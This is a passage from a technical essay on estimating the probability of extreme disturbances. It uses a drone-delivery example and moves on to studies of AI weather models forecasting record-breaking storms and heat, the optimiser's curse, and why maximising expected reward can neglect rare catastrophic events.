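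The theorem does not conflict with Bahadur and Savage, because it describes a limit and does not specify how high the threshold must be. If the disturbance in the second world caused damage that followed a bell curve centred near $1 billion, the distribution of losses would satisfy the theorem's condition. But the generalised Pareto approximation to its tail would be accurate only for thresholds near $1 billion or higher, where the company has no data.

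### Four estimates from one record

Suppose the fitted scale is 1 m/s. The table gives the results for three shapes, and for a Gaussian fitted to all the gusts, with a mean of 6 m/s and a standard deviation of 2.58 m/s. In all four cases, 1% of flights have gusts above 12 m/s.

| Curve | Gust exceeded on 1 flight in 1,000 | Gust exceeded on 1 flight in 100,000 | Chance of a gust above 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
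| Shape −0.1 | 14.1 m/s | 17.0 m/s | 1 in a billion |
| Gaussian | 14.0 m/s | 17.0 m/s | 3 in 100 million |
| Shape 0 | 14.3 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 3.4 in a million |
| Shape +0.1 | 14.6 m/s | 22.0 m/s | 28 in a million |

At the speed exceeded on 1 flight in 1,000, where the company has about ten observations, the curves differ by little more than half a metre per second. Their probabilities of exceeding 20 m/s differ by a factor of up to 28,000. The true probability in this example is 20 in a million. In a million flights on the fast route, the company would expect 28 crashes if the shape were +0.1, and almost certainly none if it were −0.1.

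The largest recorded gust is only weak evidence about the shape parameter. The chance that a record of 10,000 flights contains a gust above 17 m/s is about 82% with a shape of +0.1, 49% with a shape of zero and 9% with a shape of −0.1, so a maximum of 17 m/s makes the negative shape less plausible but does not rule it out.

Belzile and Davison's (2026) review of the method, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, gives the large-sample standard error of the shape estimate as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. For 100 exceedances and a shape near zero, that is about 0.1, so neighbouring shapes in the table are about one standard error apart. If the company's estimate is zero, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.2 to +0.2. At +0.2 the chance of a severe gust is 84 in a million, and at −0.2 it is zero, because no gust could exceed 17 m/s.

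These figures hold the scale at 1 m/s for simplicity. In a real fit, a higher shape estimate tends to come with a lower scale estimate, which narrows the range of probabilities. Even with that adjustment, shapes of −0.1 and +0.1 give probabilities that differ by a factor of several hundred.

Even so, the fit's estimate at +0.2 is less than a third of the 300 in a million that the rule of three allows, because the fit also uses the strengths of the gusts. But reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 exceedances, or a million flights. By then the company would expect to have recorded about 20 severe gusts and could estimate their rate by counting them.

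Another option is to fix the shape in advance. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) sets it to zero for a set of climate simulations because the extrapolation is particularly sensitive to the shape. This makes the estimate more stable, but the shape is then assumed rather than estimated from the data. For the drones, setting the shape to zero would give a rate of 3.4 in a million, about a sixth of the true rate.

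### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too high leaves few exceedances and a large standard error, while one that is too low includes ordinary gusts, whose pattern may differ from that of the extremes. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods for choosing the threshold and find none that is best for every distribution.

Summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016 illustrates the problem. The record includes 3,311 days with more than 2 mm of rain. Fourteen methods based on the generalised Pareto distribution gave thresholds from about 14 to 53 mm, so 663 days exceeded the lowest and 34 the highest. The estimated shape parameter varied from 0.07 to 0.24. Yet the estimates of the 100-year level, the daily rainfall that the yearly maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding, all fell between 108 and 125 mm.

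This agreement is reassuring, but the record covers 139 years, so estimating a 100-year level requires little extrapolation. A second group of methods, most of which assume a heavy tail, gave levels from 48 to 348 mm. The lowest is clearly wrong, since about 45 days in the record had more than 48 mm of rain.

For some distributions, no practical threshold is high enough for the limit to apply. Gaussian data have a theoretical shape of zero, but the excesses approach the limit so slowly that, according to Belzile and Davison, the shape is negative in practice. This is why the Gaussian in the table gives results close to those for a shape of −0.1.

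The usual standard error measures the uncertainty from having only 100 exceedances, assuming they follow a generalised Pareto distribution, so it doesn't include this kind of mismatch. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves that an interval for the shape cannot be valid across a broad family of distributions unless it also allows for the worst error the approximation could cause. To allow for that error, the paper assumes an upper limit on it.

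### Disturbances with a different cause

Extrapolation works only if the largest disturbances continue the pattern of the recorded ones. Suppose the recorded gusts come from ordinary weather, and their distribution has a shape of −0.1, but severe gusts come from downbursts, which are columns of cold air that fall out of thunderstorms and spread along the ground. If a downburst hits 1 flight in 40,000 and four out of five produce gusts above 20 m/s, severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 50,000, as before.

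A record of 10,000 flights has a 78% chance of containing no downburst. In that case, even a perfect fit to the ordinary gusts gives a probability of 1 in a billion, which is 20,000 times too low. The curve would still pass tests of fit, since it describes every gust in the record. More flights without a downburst would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

The theorem still holds, but the threshold would have to be above nearly all ordinary gusts, so that only downbursts remained. If the company knows about downbursts, it can estimate their frequency and strength separately, perhaps from thunderstorm records, but it cannot do this for a cause no one has thought of.

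A curve fitted to wind speeds also gives no probability for other kinds of disturbance, such as a collision with a bird. Some disturbances are dangerous only in combination, such as a strong gust while ice is forming on the rotors. If each occurs on 1 flight in 100, both occur on 1 in 10,000 when they are independent, and on 1 in 100 when they always occur together.

Engelke and colleagues measure this dependence by the probability that one quantity is extreme given that the other is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" becomes stricter. With several quantities, no simple formula like the generalised Pareto distribution covers every pattern of dependence. Estimating the pattern also requires records of several quantities being extreme at once, which are scarcer than records of any one being extreme.

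### When the climate changes

The method also assumes that the tail stays the same over time. Belzile and Davison say the most common complications are clustered extremes and a distribution that changes over time. They used only the Padua data from July, August and September to reduce the effect of the seasons and, for simplicity, assumed that the climate was the same across 139 summers.

A small shift in gust speeds can greatly change the probability of extreme gusts. If every gust became 1 m/s stronger, the chance of exceeding 20 m/s would rise by a factor of 2.7 with a shape of zero, and by a factor of 8 under the Gaussian. The company could use only recent flights, but it would then have fewer exceedances and a larger standard error.

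### Physical limits and records from elsewhere

One reply to these difficulties is that engineers have information beyond their own record. Physical laws can rule out some tails of the distribution, and other people may have collected data for much longer.

A physical limit helps most when it is close to the dangerous range. If hills sheltered the route so well that no gust could exceed 19 m/s, the company would not need to estimate the chance of one above 20 m/s. A limit of 100 m/s hardly helps, because a curve with a shape of +0.1 cut off at that speed still gives a chance of 28 in a million. A distant limit can be more useful for losses, since any ceiling on them makes it possible to put a finite confidence limit on the average loss.

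Longer records can narrow the range considerably. Suppose nearby weather stations supply 3,000 independent exceedances, which give a shape of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02. If the company uses this shape and keeps its own scale of 1 m/s, the chance of a severe gust lies between about 10 and 37 in a million, instead of between zero and 84. This assumes that the tail has the same shape at the stations as between the buildings where the drones fly. Collecting that many independent exceedances also takes many years, because a single storm can cross several stations and produce exceedances that are not independent.

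Extremes can also be simulated. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) compares estimates from simulated rare events with generalised Pareto fits to samples of 400 values. Each fit uses only the values above the 90th percentile, about 40 of them, which implies a standard error of about 0.16 for a shape parameter near zero. Simulations can produce many more extremes, but these are useful only if the simulator represents such events correctly. Engelke and colleagues report that weather models learned from data generalise less well than physical models to events more extreme than any in their training data.

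## Whether AI weather models can forecast extremes absent from their training data

A curve fitted to past gusts uses only their strengths, while an AI weather model might learn how weather develops. The same physical laws govern a breeze and a hurricane, so a model that learned those laws from ordinary weather could in principle predict how a storm grows stronger than any in its training data.

Researchers can test this idea directly by deleting strong storms from the training data, training an AI weather model on the rest, and having it forecast real storms of the deleted kind. These models learn mainly from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model, and those years contain many strong storms. The delivery company could not run this test because its record contains no severe gusts.

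### Deleting the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. FourCastNet is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere, described by 20 variables on a global grid, and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. The network is thus a learned version of the function f, for a system without a controller.

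The air pressure at the centre of a cyclone falls as the storm strengthens, so Sun and colleagues used pressure to decide what to delete. Their cut-off was 988 hectopascals (hPa), which in ERA5 corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-step scale of cyclone strength. They made five training sets from the data for 1979 to 2015:

| Training set | What Sun and colleagues removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
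| No strong cyclones | All times with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
| Random | Another quarter, chosen at random from times without strong cyclones |
| No Western Pacific | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Times with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

They trained five models on each set, each starting from different random values, for 25 in all. The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, their rough equivalent of Category 5 in ERA5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

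One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours in 2023. With the full or the random training set, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts, though about a day late. Without strong cyclones in the training data, Lee weakened at first in every forecast and then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated an error.

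The results for all 20 storms were similar. When the forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones followed its growth for about a day. The growth then slowed sharply at the edge of the training data, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after the crossing, the predicted storm weakened towards the pressures in the training data. None of these 5,100 forecasts reached the lowest pressure of the real storm. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the computation had become unstable and was about to break down.

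The models trained on the random set had equally little data but did about as well as the models trained on everything, so a shortage of data does not explain the result. Both groups somewhat underestimated the storms' strength.

The usual accuracy measures did not reveal the failure. The models trained without strong cyclones scored about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Cyclones cover very little of the globe. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.5% of grid points in climate simulations. A large error in so small an area hardly changes a global average, so a weather service that chose its model by average accuracy would have had no reason to reject one trained without strong cyclones.

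### Strong cyclones in another ocean

The models trained without strong cyclones in a single ocean did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs include location information, which could have tied what a model learned to one region.

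The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these were not enough for the models to forecast strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The models needed examples of strong storms that work in the same way as tropical cyclones, and where those storms had occurred mattered less.

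Sun and colleagues tested one kind of extreme event and one model, which they chose partly because it takes little compute to train. They expect other current models, which learn in much the same way, to fail too. But they call for similar experiments on heatwaves and other extremes, some of which may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### The dispute over broken records

Retraining takes a lot of computing power, so most researchers test finished models on records broken after the training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, did this for heat, cold and wind. They defined the record for each place and month as the most extreme ERA5 value between 1979 and 2017. They then compared how well three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and HRES, a physics-based model run by the European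 Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, forecast later weather that broke these records.

HRES outperformed the AI models, which underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. Their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence that such models are structurally limited in forecasting unprecedented weather. Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's co-authors, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

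Four papers from June and October 2026 challenge this interpretation. Two of them, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), argue that even a perfect model could score badly in such a test. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested predict a single number for each place and time, and are trained to minimise the squared error. The number that does this is the average of all the outcomes that could follow.

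Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. On 16% of such days the temperature breaks the record, and on those days it averages about 41°C, so the forecast is 3°C too low. On days above 42°C, the forecast is 4.7°C too low on average. In a test restricted to record-breaking days, this forecaster's predictions would always be too low, and by more when the record was broken by more, even though no forecaster could do better.

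HRES simulates one possible future rather than averaging over many, so it predicts extremes more often, including many that don't occur. A test restricted to cases where a record was broken does not count those false alarms.

### Misses and false alarms

Biegert, Zhang (who led the original study) and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, over land in 2022. All four models started from the same data, and their forecasts were checked against that data.

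When Biegert and colleagues scored only the broken records, HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind at every lead time from one to ten days, which agrees with the original study. They then used a score that includes false alarms, and HRES was worst at the longer lead times. Their counts of hits, misses and false alarms show why. The table converts them to numbers per 100 records that occurred:

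| Model | Heat records forecast | False heat alarms | Wind records forecast | False wind alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

Which model is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For heat, HRES catches 23 more records than GraphCast but raises 69 more false alarms, so it is the better guide if a missed record is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. For wind, it is better if a miss is more than about 1.5 times as harmful. For the delivery company, a false alarm means sending a drone by the cautious route and a miss can mean losing it, so HRES would be the obvious choice of these four. The second score, by contrast, penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on either side of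 the record. Biegert and colleagues accept that it may not suit users for whom a miss is more harmful.

However, a forecaster can adjust for a model's past errors. If temperature records are often broken when GraphCast predicts two degrees below the record, the forecaster can issue a warning at that level. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) evaluated this approach in June in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They replaced each single-number forecast with a distribution based on what happened after similar forecasts, and scored the part of the distribution beyond the record. On forecasts for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. The October comparison used the same method on data from 2022. Its results were less uniform, and HRES did best at short lead times.

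The method fits the correction to the same year that it scores, so it measures the information in a forecast under favourable conditions. Like the empirical distribution, it gives no probability to outcomes more extreme than any in the data used for the fit. When the correction was fitted to 2018 and 2019 and applied to 2020, the loss of accuracy was generally larger at more extreme thresholds.

### Ensembles and record heat

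Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble of several dozen forecasts. The fraction of forecasts that break a record is used as the probability that the record will be broken. The European Centre has long done this with its physics-based model, running it 50 times from slightly different starting states. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now also testing these newer AI models.

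Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. At a lead time of three days, a standard measure of error in the predicted probability of a record was 21% lower for WeatherGen and 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records set were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts. The equivalent share was 11–21% for WeatherGen and 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its probabilities were still less accurate overall than those of the AI models.

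These percentages come from comparisons with the European Centre's estimates of the weather, from which all the forecasts started. Wessel and colleagues also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, but 50–52% of the station records were hotter than all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. This is partly because the forecasts describe average conditions over a grid cell, while a station measures one spot. Even so, the hottest forecast in an AI ensemble would have been too low as an upper bound for about half the local records.

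The choice of reference data can change which model ranks higher. The European Centre's estimates contain about 796,000 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble predicted the probability of records better at some lead times. An older AI model trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the European Centre's estimates.

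Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles further beyond the old records, on heat, cold and wind in 2022, with ERA5 as the truth. They measured how far each new value exceeded the old record in units of normal year-to-year variation. Two days ahead, the AI models' errors beyond the old record were 18–34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. For wind, three models had errors 16–19% lower, and the fourth had errors 29% higher. When the threshold was moved to two units beyond the record, the AI models' advantage for heat rose to 55–62%.

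Most of this rise comes from cases in which no such heat occurred, so it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it looks. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it happened, and the score penalises those false alarms. WeatherNext 2 predicted it only about two-thirds as often as it happened. Its overall score was 61% better, but its forecasts were 18% worse in the cases where the heat did occur. There were only 28 such cases, each one grid cell at one time, and several may belong to the same heatwave. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that the old records came from ERA5, which may put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's.

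The results for cold are better evidence. For cold that occurred two units beyond the record, all four AI models had lower errors than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half the ensemble's. Part of the original finding also held up for wind. When Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to single-number forecasts for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on broken wind records whichever data they used as the truth, but the ranking for heat and cold depended on that choice.

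### The paths and the strength of cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones with sustained winds of at least 64 knots (33 m/s). For 53 of the storms, all from 2025, they used models further trained on the European Centre's operational data. They turned the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and measured how much of the probability lay around the storm's actual position. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, did better on 78%. For storms from 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast did better on 68%.

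The AI models still underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. This fits the earlier experiment, in which models trained without any strong cyclones also predicted the paths well. Sun and colleagues explain that cyclones are steered by large-scale winds, which are not rare. A cyclone's strength depends on what happens near its centre, where examples are scarce.

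The training examples are also partly wrong, because ERA5 understates the highest winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast first learned from ERA5, and after further training their storms were still similar in strength to those in ERA5. More years of ERA5 data would not correct this error, because they would understate the winds too.

### Local records and unseen kinds of event

The dispute conflates two questions: whether a model can forecast a value that is new for a particular place, and whether it can forecast an event unlike any in its training data. Almost all the evidence from record-breaking weather concerns the first question.

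Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions that the training data contain for somewhere else, and that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. For example, the temperature in London on 19 July 2022 exceeded the local record for 1979–2017. It was also higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble in forecasts made 12 and 36 hours ahead, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. But such temperatures are common in southern Spain, and the AI models learned from the whole globe.

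Similarly, when models were trained without strong cyclones from one ocean, the training data still contained strong cyclones from elsewhere. A Category 5 storm in the Western Pacific was new for that ocean, but the forecasts were often good. The forecasts failed when strong cyclones from every ocean were removed, which made such storms a new kind of event.

The argument about averages does not explain that failure, because the models trained on the full and random sets had the same design and training objective, and they did forecast Category 5 storms. None of the four replies included a model retrained without extremes, so they do not show that an ensemble would have passed this test. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and they suggest such retraining experiments as further work.

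### Generating storms that no one has recorded

If the training data lack a kind of event, giving more weight to rare events during training does not help, because there are no examples to weight. Researchers can try to add artificial examples instead. The KIT press release lists simulated extremes among its proposed remedies, but the simulations have to be realistic.

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a generative model of rainfall in southeast Texas. It takes the first hours of a real storm and a short description of the desired storm, such as its duration and intensity, and produces many possible continuations hour by hour. They trained it on 268 of the 389 storms in a record covering only ten years.

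To test StormGen on unseen extremes, Tsao and colleagues removed from its training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, about 11 of the 32 came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically as the storms became more severe. Starting from a single hour of Harvey's rain, the model produced 64 storms that lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the available record of Harvey.

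This result is more encouraging than FourCastNet's, but the task was easier in two ways. StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. The boundary also depended on duration and intensity together, so a withheld storm may have combined a duration and an intensity that each appeared separately in the training data.

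Tsao and colleagues checked whether the standard version of StormGen produces realistic storms. At the finest scale, the generated rainfall had 89% of the spatial variation of observed rainfall, compared with 7% for an established method that moves recorded storms to new locations. The generated storms were about as far from their nearest training examples as real held-out storms were, which suggests that StormGen was not copying. Its catalogue contained a close match for about 45% of the most severe 2% of reference storms. An equally large catalogue of real storms matched 33%, a difference within the margin of error, and the relocation method matched 3%.

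These checks measure how closely the generated storms resemble observed ones, but not whether they are physically possible or how often they would occur. The catalogue is also skewed towards longer and wetter storms, which affects any frequency calculated from it. Tsao and colleagues therefore recommend treating the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of record. An engineer can use them to test whether a drainage system would cope with a given storm, but not to estimate how often the system would fail.

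Checking forecasts against physical laws is a stricter test. In a real cyclone, the pull of low pressure towards the centre roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air, except near the ground. Sun and colleagues found this balance in ERA5, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre. The models trained on all the data violated it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, although they forecast the strength of the storms far better. A forecast can therefore get a storm's strength roughly right even when the winds and pressures it predicts are inconsistent with each other.

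Rare event sampling uses a conventional physics-based model to run many simulations, stopping those that are not heading towards an extreme event and making slightly altered copies of those that are. Researchers can also estimate how often the event would occur by keeping track of the copying. It is difficult to recognise early which simulations are promising, so AI-boosted rare event sampling uses quick AI forecasts to identify them. A poor AI forecast mostly wastes computing time, because the physics-based model still produces the storm. Sun and colleagues suggest adding these simulated storms to the training data of AI models.

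Checking the estimated frequencies of the rarest storms is harder. According to Sun and colleagues, this requires a reference dataset at least hundreds of years long. ERA5 is too short, so the reference would have to come from a physics-based climate model, whose errors would affect the check.

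## Why maximising expected reward does not by itself keep a system safe

An error in the estimated frequency of gusts or storms does harm only if it changes what someone does. For controllers that maximise expected reward, the argument that it will do so is short:

1. Designers choose the policy with the highest average reward under the estimated distribution, P-hat.
2. P-hat gives the worst disturbances too little probability, or none.
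3. What a policy does in those disturbances therefore has little or no effect on whether the designers choose it.

Maximising expected reward does not by itself keep a system safe, because the reward under each disturbance d is weighted by that disturbance's estimated probability, P-hat(d). If P-hat(d) is zero, the disturbance contributes nothing to the total, however low the reward. If P-hat(d) is small, a crash that reduces the reward by B lowers the total by only P-hat(d) × B.

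### The delivery company's choice

Suppose the fast route earns $10 per flight, the cautious route earns $9, and a crash costs $100,000. Severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 50,000 and always cause a crash on the fast route, so crashes cost that route an average of $2 per flight. Its true expected reward is $8, so the cautious route is better by $1 per flight, or $1 million a year at one million flights a year.

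The company doesn't know the true distribution. If it estimates by counting and its record contains no severe gust, which happens 82% of the time, the fast route has the highest expected reward, $10, so the company picks it. Raising the cost of a crash to $1 billion would change nothing, because that cost is multiplied by an estimated probability of zero. The table shows the results for other estimates from earlier in the example.

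| Distribution | Severe gusts per million flights | Average reward of the fast route | Crash cost above which the cautious route wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20 | $8.00 | $50,000 |
| Count, no severe gust in the record | 0 | $10.00 | No cost is high enough |
| Count, one severe gust in the record | 100 | $0.00 | $10,000 |
| Fitted Gaussian | 0.03 | $9.997 | $33 million |
| Fitted tail, shape 0 | 3.4 | $9.66 | $290,000 |
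| Fitted tail, shape +0.1 | 28 | $7.20 | $36,000 |

The company chooses the cautious route whenever its estimate of the rate is above 10 in a million, so it can choose correctly even with a poor estimate. An estimate five times too high does no harm here, but one less than half the true rate leads to the wrong route.

With the Gaussian, the company could still get the right answer by pricing a crash at more than $33 million. But it would then apply that price to hazards whose frequency it has measured well. If a battery fault wrecks 1 drone in 5,000 on either route, each flight would appear to lose $6,600, and the company would stop flying.

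### How far the premises hold

Reinforcement learning normally maximises average reward, as the argument assumes. A system trained by trial and error may never compute P-hat explicitly, but the disturbances in its training runs serve as its recorded data.

Some learned controllers do more than maximise expected reward. The canyon drone built by Hadjiloizou and colleagues, for example, blocks any action that could be unsafe within its disturbance bound. If the bound contains a severe gust, the drone blocks actions which that gust could make unsafe, however little weight the gust has in the expected reward. However, the bound comes from a learned distribution, so it will be too narrow if that distribution has too little spread. Yang and colleagues, whose humanoid has a risk-aware safety layer, write that the guarantees of such controllers "fundamentally depend on accurate characterization of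 the disturbance distribution".

P-hat underestimates the probability of the worst disturbances for most records, but not all. The 18% of companies with a severe gust in their records would overestimate its rate and choose the cautious route. A company that fitted a distribution with a heavy enough tail would also choose the cautious route.

Even when both premises hold, they show only that the choice of policy ignores what happens in severe gusts. The chosen policy could still be safe by luck. If the cautious route were also the quicker one, the company would take it without considering gusts. The danger arises because protection usually adds weight, time or energy use on ordinary flights, so maximising the average reward favours removing it.

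### A wrong distribution and a wrong objective

With the true distribution, the company would have chosen the cautious route. But accurate probabilities do not always lead to a safe choice. Suppose a crash costs $20,000 instead of $100,000. The fast route's true average is then $9.60, so a company that knows P exactly and maximises expected reward will choose it. It will lose about 20 drones a year, costing $400,000, and earn an extra $1 million from faster deliveries.

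One response is that the price is too low. If $20,000 covers the drone and the parcel but not the danger to people below, the company should add that danger to the price. Once the total exceeds $50,000, the cautious route has the higher average reward, and there is nothing wrong with maximising the average.

This response is weak because the right penalty depends on everything else in the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a system with a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if that leads to more expected reward elsewhere. Suppose customers start paying more for speed, and the fast route's lead grows from $1 to $3 per flight. The cautious route then wins only if a crash costs more than $150,000, so a penalty of $100,000 no longer keeps the drones off the fast route. A limit of one crash per million flights would still rule the fast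 route out. The textbook recommends separating "what we want" from "what must not happen" for this reason.

A fixed penalty per unit of harm also gives many small harms the same score as a few large ones with the same total. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that causes no harm in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 units of harm in each of the other ten. Its average harm is 10 units, the same as that of a policy that causes exactly 10 units every time. Raising the penalty per unit leaves their average penalties equal. To make the steadier policy score better, a designer has to change how the score depends on harm, for instance by giving 100 units of harm in a run more than ten times the penalty for 10 units.

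A defender of expected reward can call that a better choice of crash penalty too, and the distinction hardly matters for a company that risks only its own drones. It matters more when crashes harm people who get nothing from the deliveries. Any fixed penalty implies that a rise in delivery fees justifies more crashes, and few of those people would accept that.

Correcting the price or adding a limit helps only if P-hat gives the disturbance a realistic probability. Correcting P-hat alone would not stop the company from accepting 20 crashes a year at $20,000 each.

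### The optimiser's curse

A learning algorithm may score thousands of policies and keep the best, which makes the errors in P-hat more harmful. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even if every option's estimated value is unbiased, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high on average.

In a simple case, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

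Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth no more than its estimate. Its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If they are −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found an error in their simulation.) The curse also weakens when the options share the same errors, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't affect the choice. Policies scored on the same record share many errors, but they don't share errors about a disturbance that makes only some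 of them fail.

Suppose the company has several fast routes, each with a different hazard. Each hazard occurs independently on 1 flight in 50,000 and causes a $100,000 crash, so every fast route is worth an average of $8 per flight. A route's estimated value is $10 if its hazard is absent from the record, $0 if the hazard appears once, and less if it appears more often. These estimates average $8, so they are unbiased. With one fast route, there is an 18% chance that its hazard appears in the record and the company takes the cautious route. With three, the company takes the cautious route only if all three hazards appear, which has a 0.6% chance. Otherwise it picks a route whose hazard is missing from the record and expects $10 per flight, but gets $8 on average.

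A search that can adjust a policy piece by piece does more damage. Suppose a drone faces 100 hazards of this kind and can carry a separate protection against each one for $0.05 per flight. Each protection is actually worth $2 per flight. The search keeps the 18 or so protections whose hazards appear in the record and removes the other 82 or so. The estimated chance of a crash is then zero, but the true chance is the missing mass, about 1 in 600.

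Checking that a model is accurate does not prevent this kind of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no method could raise employment above the level that random assignment achieves. A published method for choosing and evaluating assignments still produced estimated gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% claimed in studies of the real problem. The method's developers have since begun to estimate its benefits without relying on a model, and the paper calls the preliminary results promising.

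The reported gains can be false even when the model is accurate on held-out data, because those data reflect past decisions. The new policy makes different decisions, and it favours those for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. Fitting one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it doesn't solve the problem, since both can have the same bias. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that Bastani and colleagues reviewed, 53 evaluated policies in a way that is open to this error. Splitting the drone data doesn't help either, because if 10,000 flights contain no severe gust, neither half contains one.

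*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) calculates the expected size of the bias and subtracts it, which can correct for ordinary sampling noise. But on a record without severe gusts, every flight by the fast route would have earned exactly $10, so the data contain no variation to calculate a correction from.

Another approach is to keep the system close to its training data. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, warns that a learned controller may "exploit" errors in its model by moving into unfamiliar states. Her method allows only actions after which the controller can stay in well-sampled states for the rest of the run. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, a loose restriction let the robot fall over and a very strict one made it stand still. The restriction is learned from the same data, and Kang acknowledges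 that it can also fail outside them. Her formulation has no term for disturbances, so it does not account for a severe gust pushing the drone into an unfamiliar state.

### The Bayesian reply

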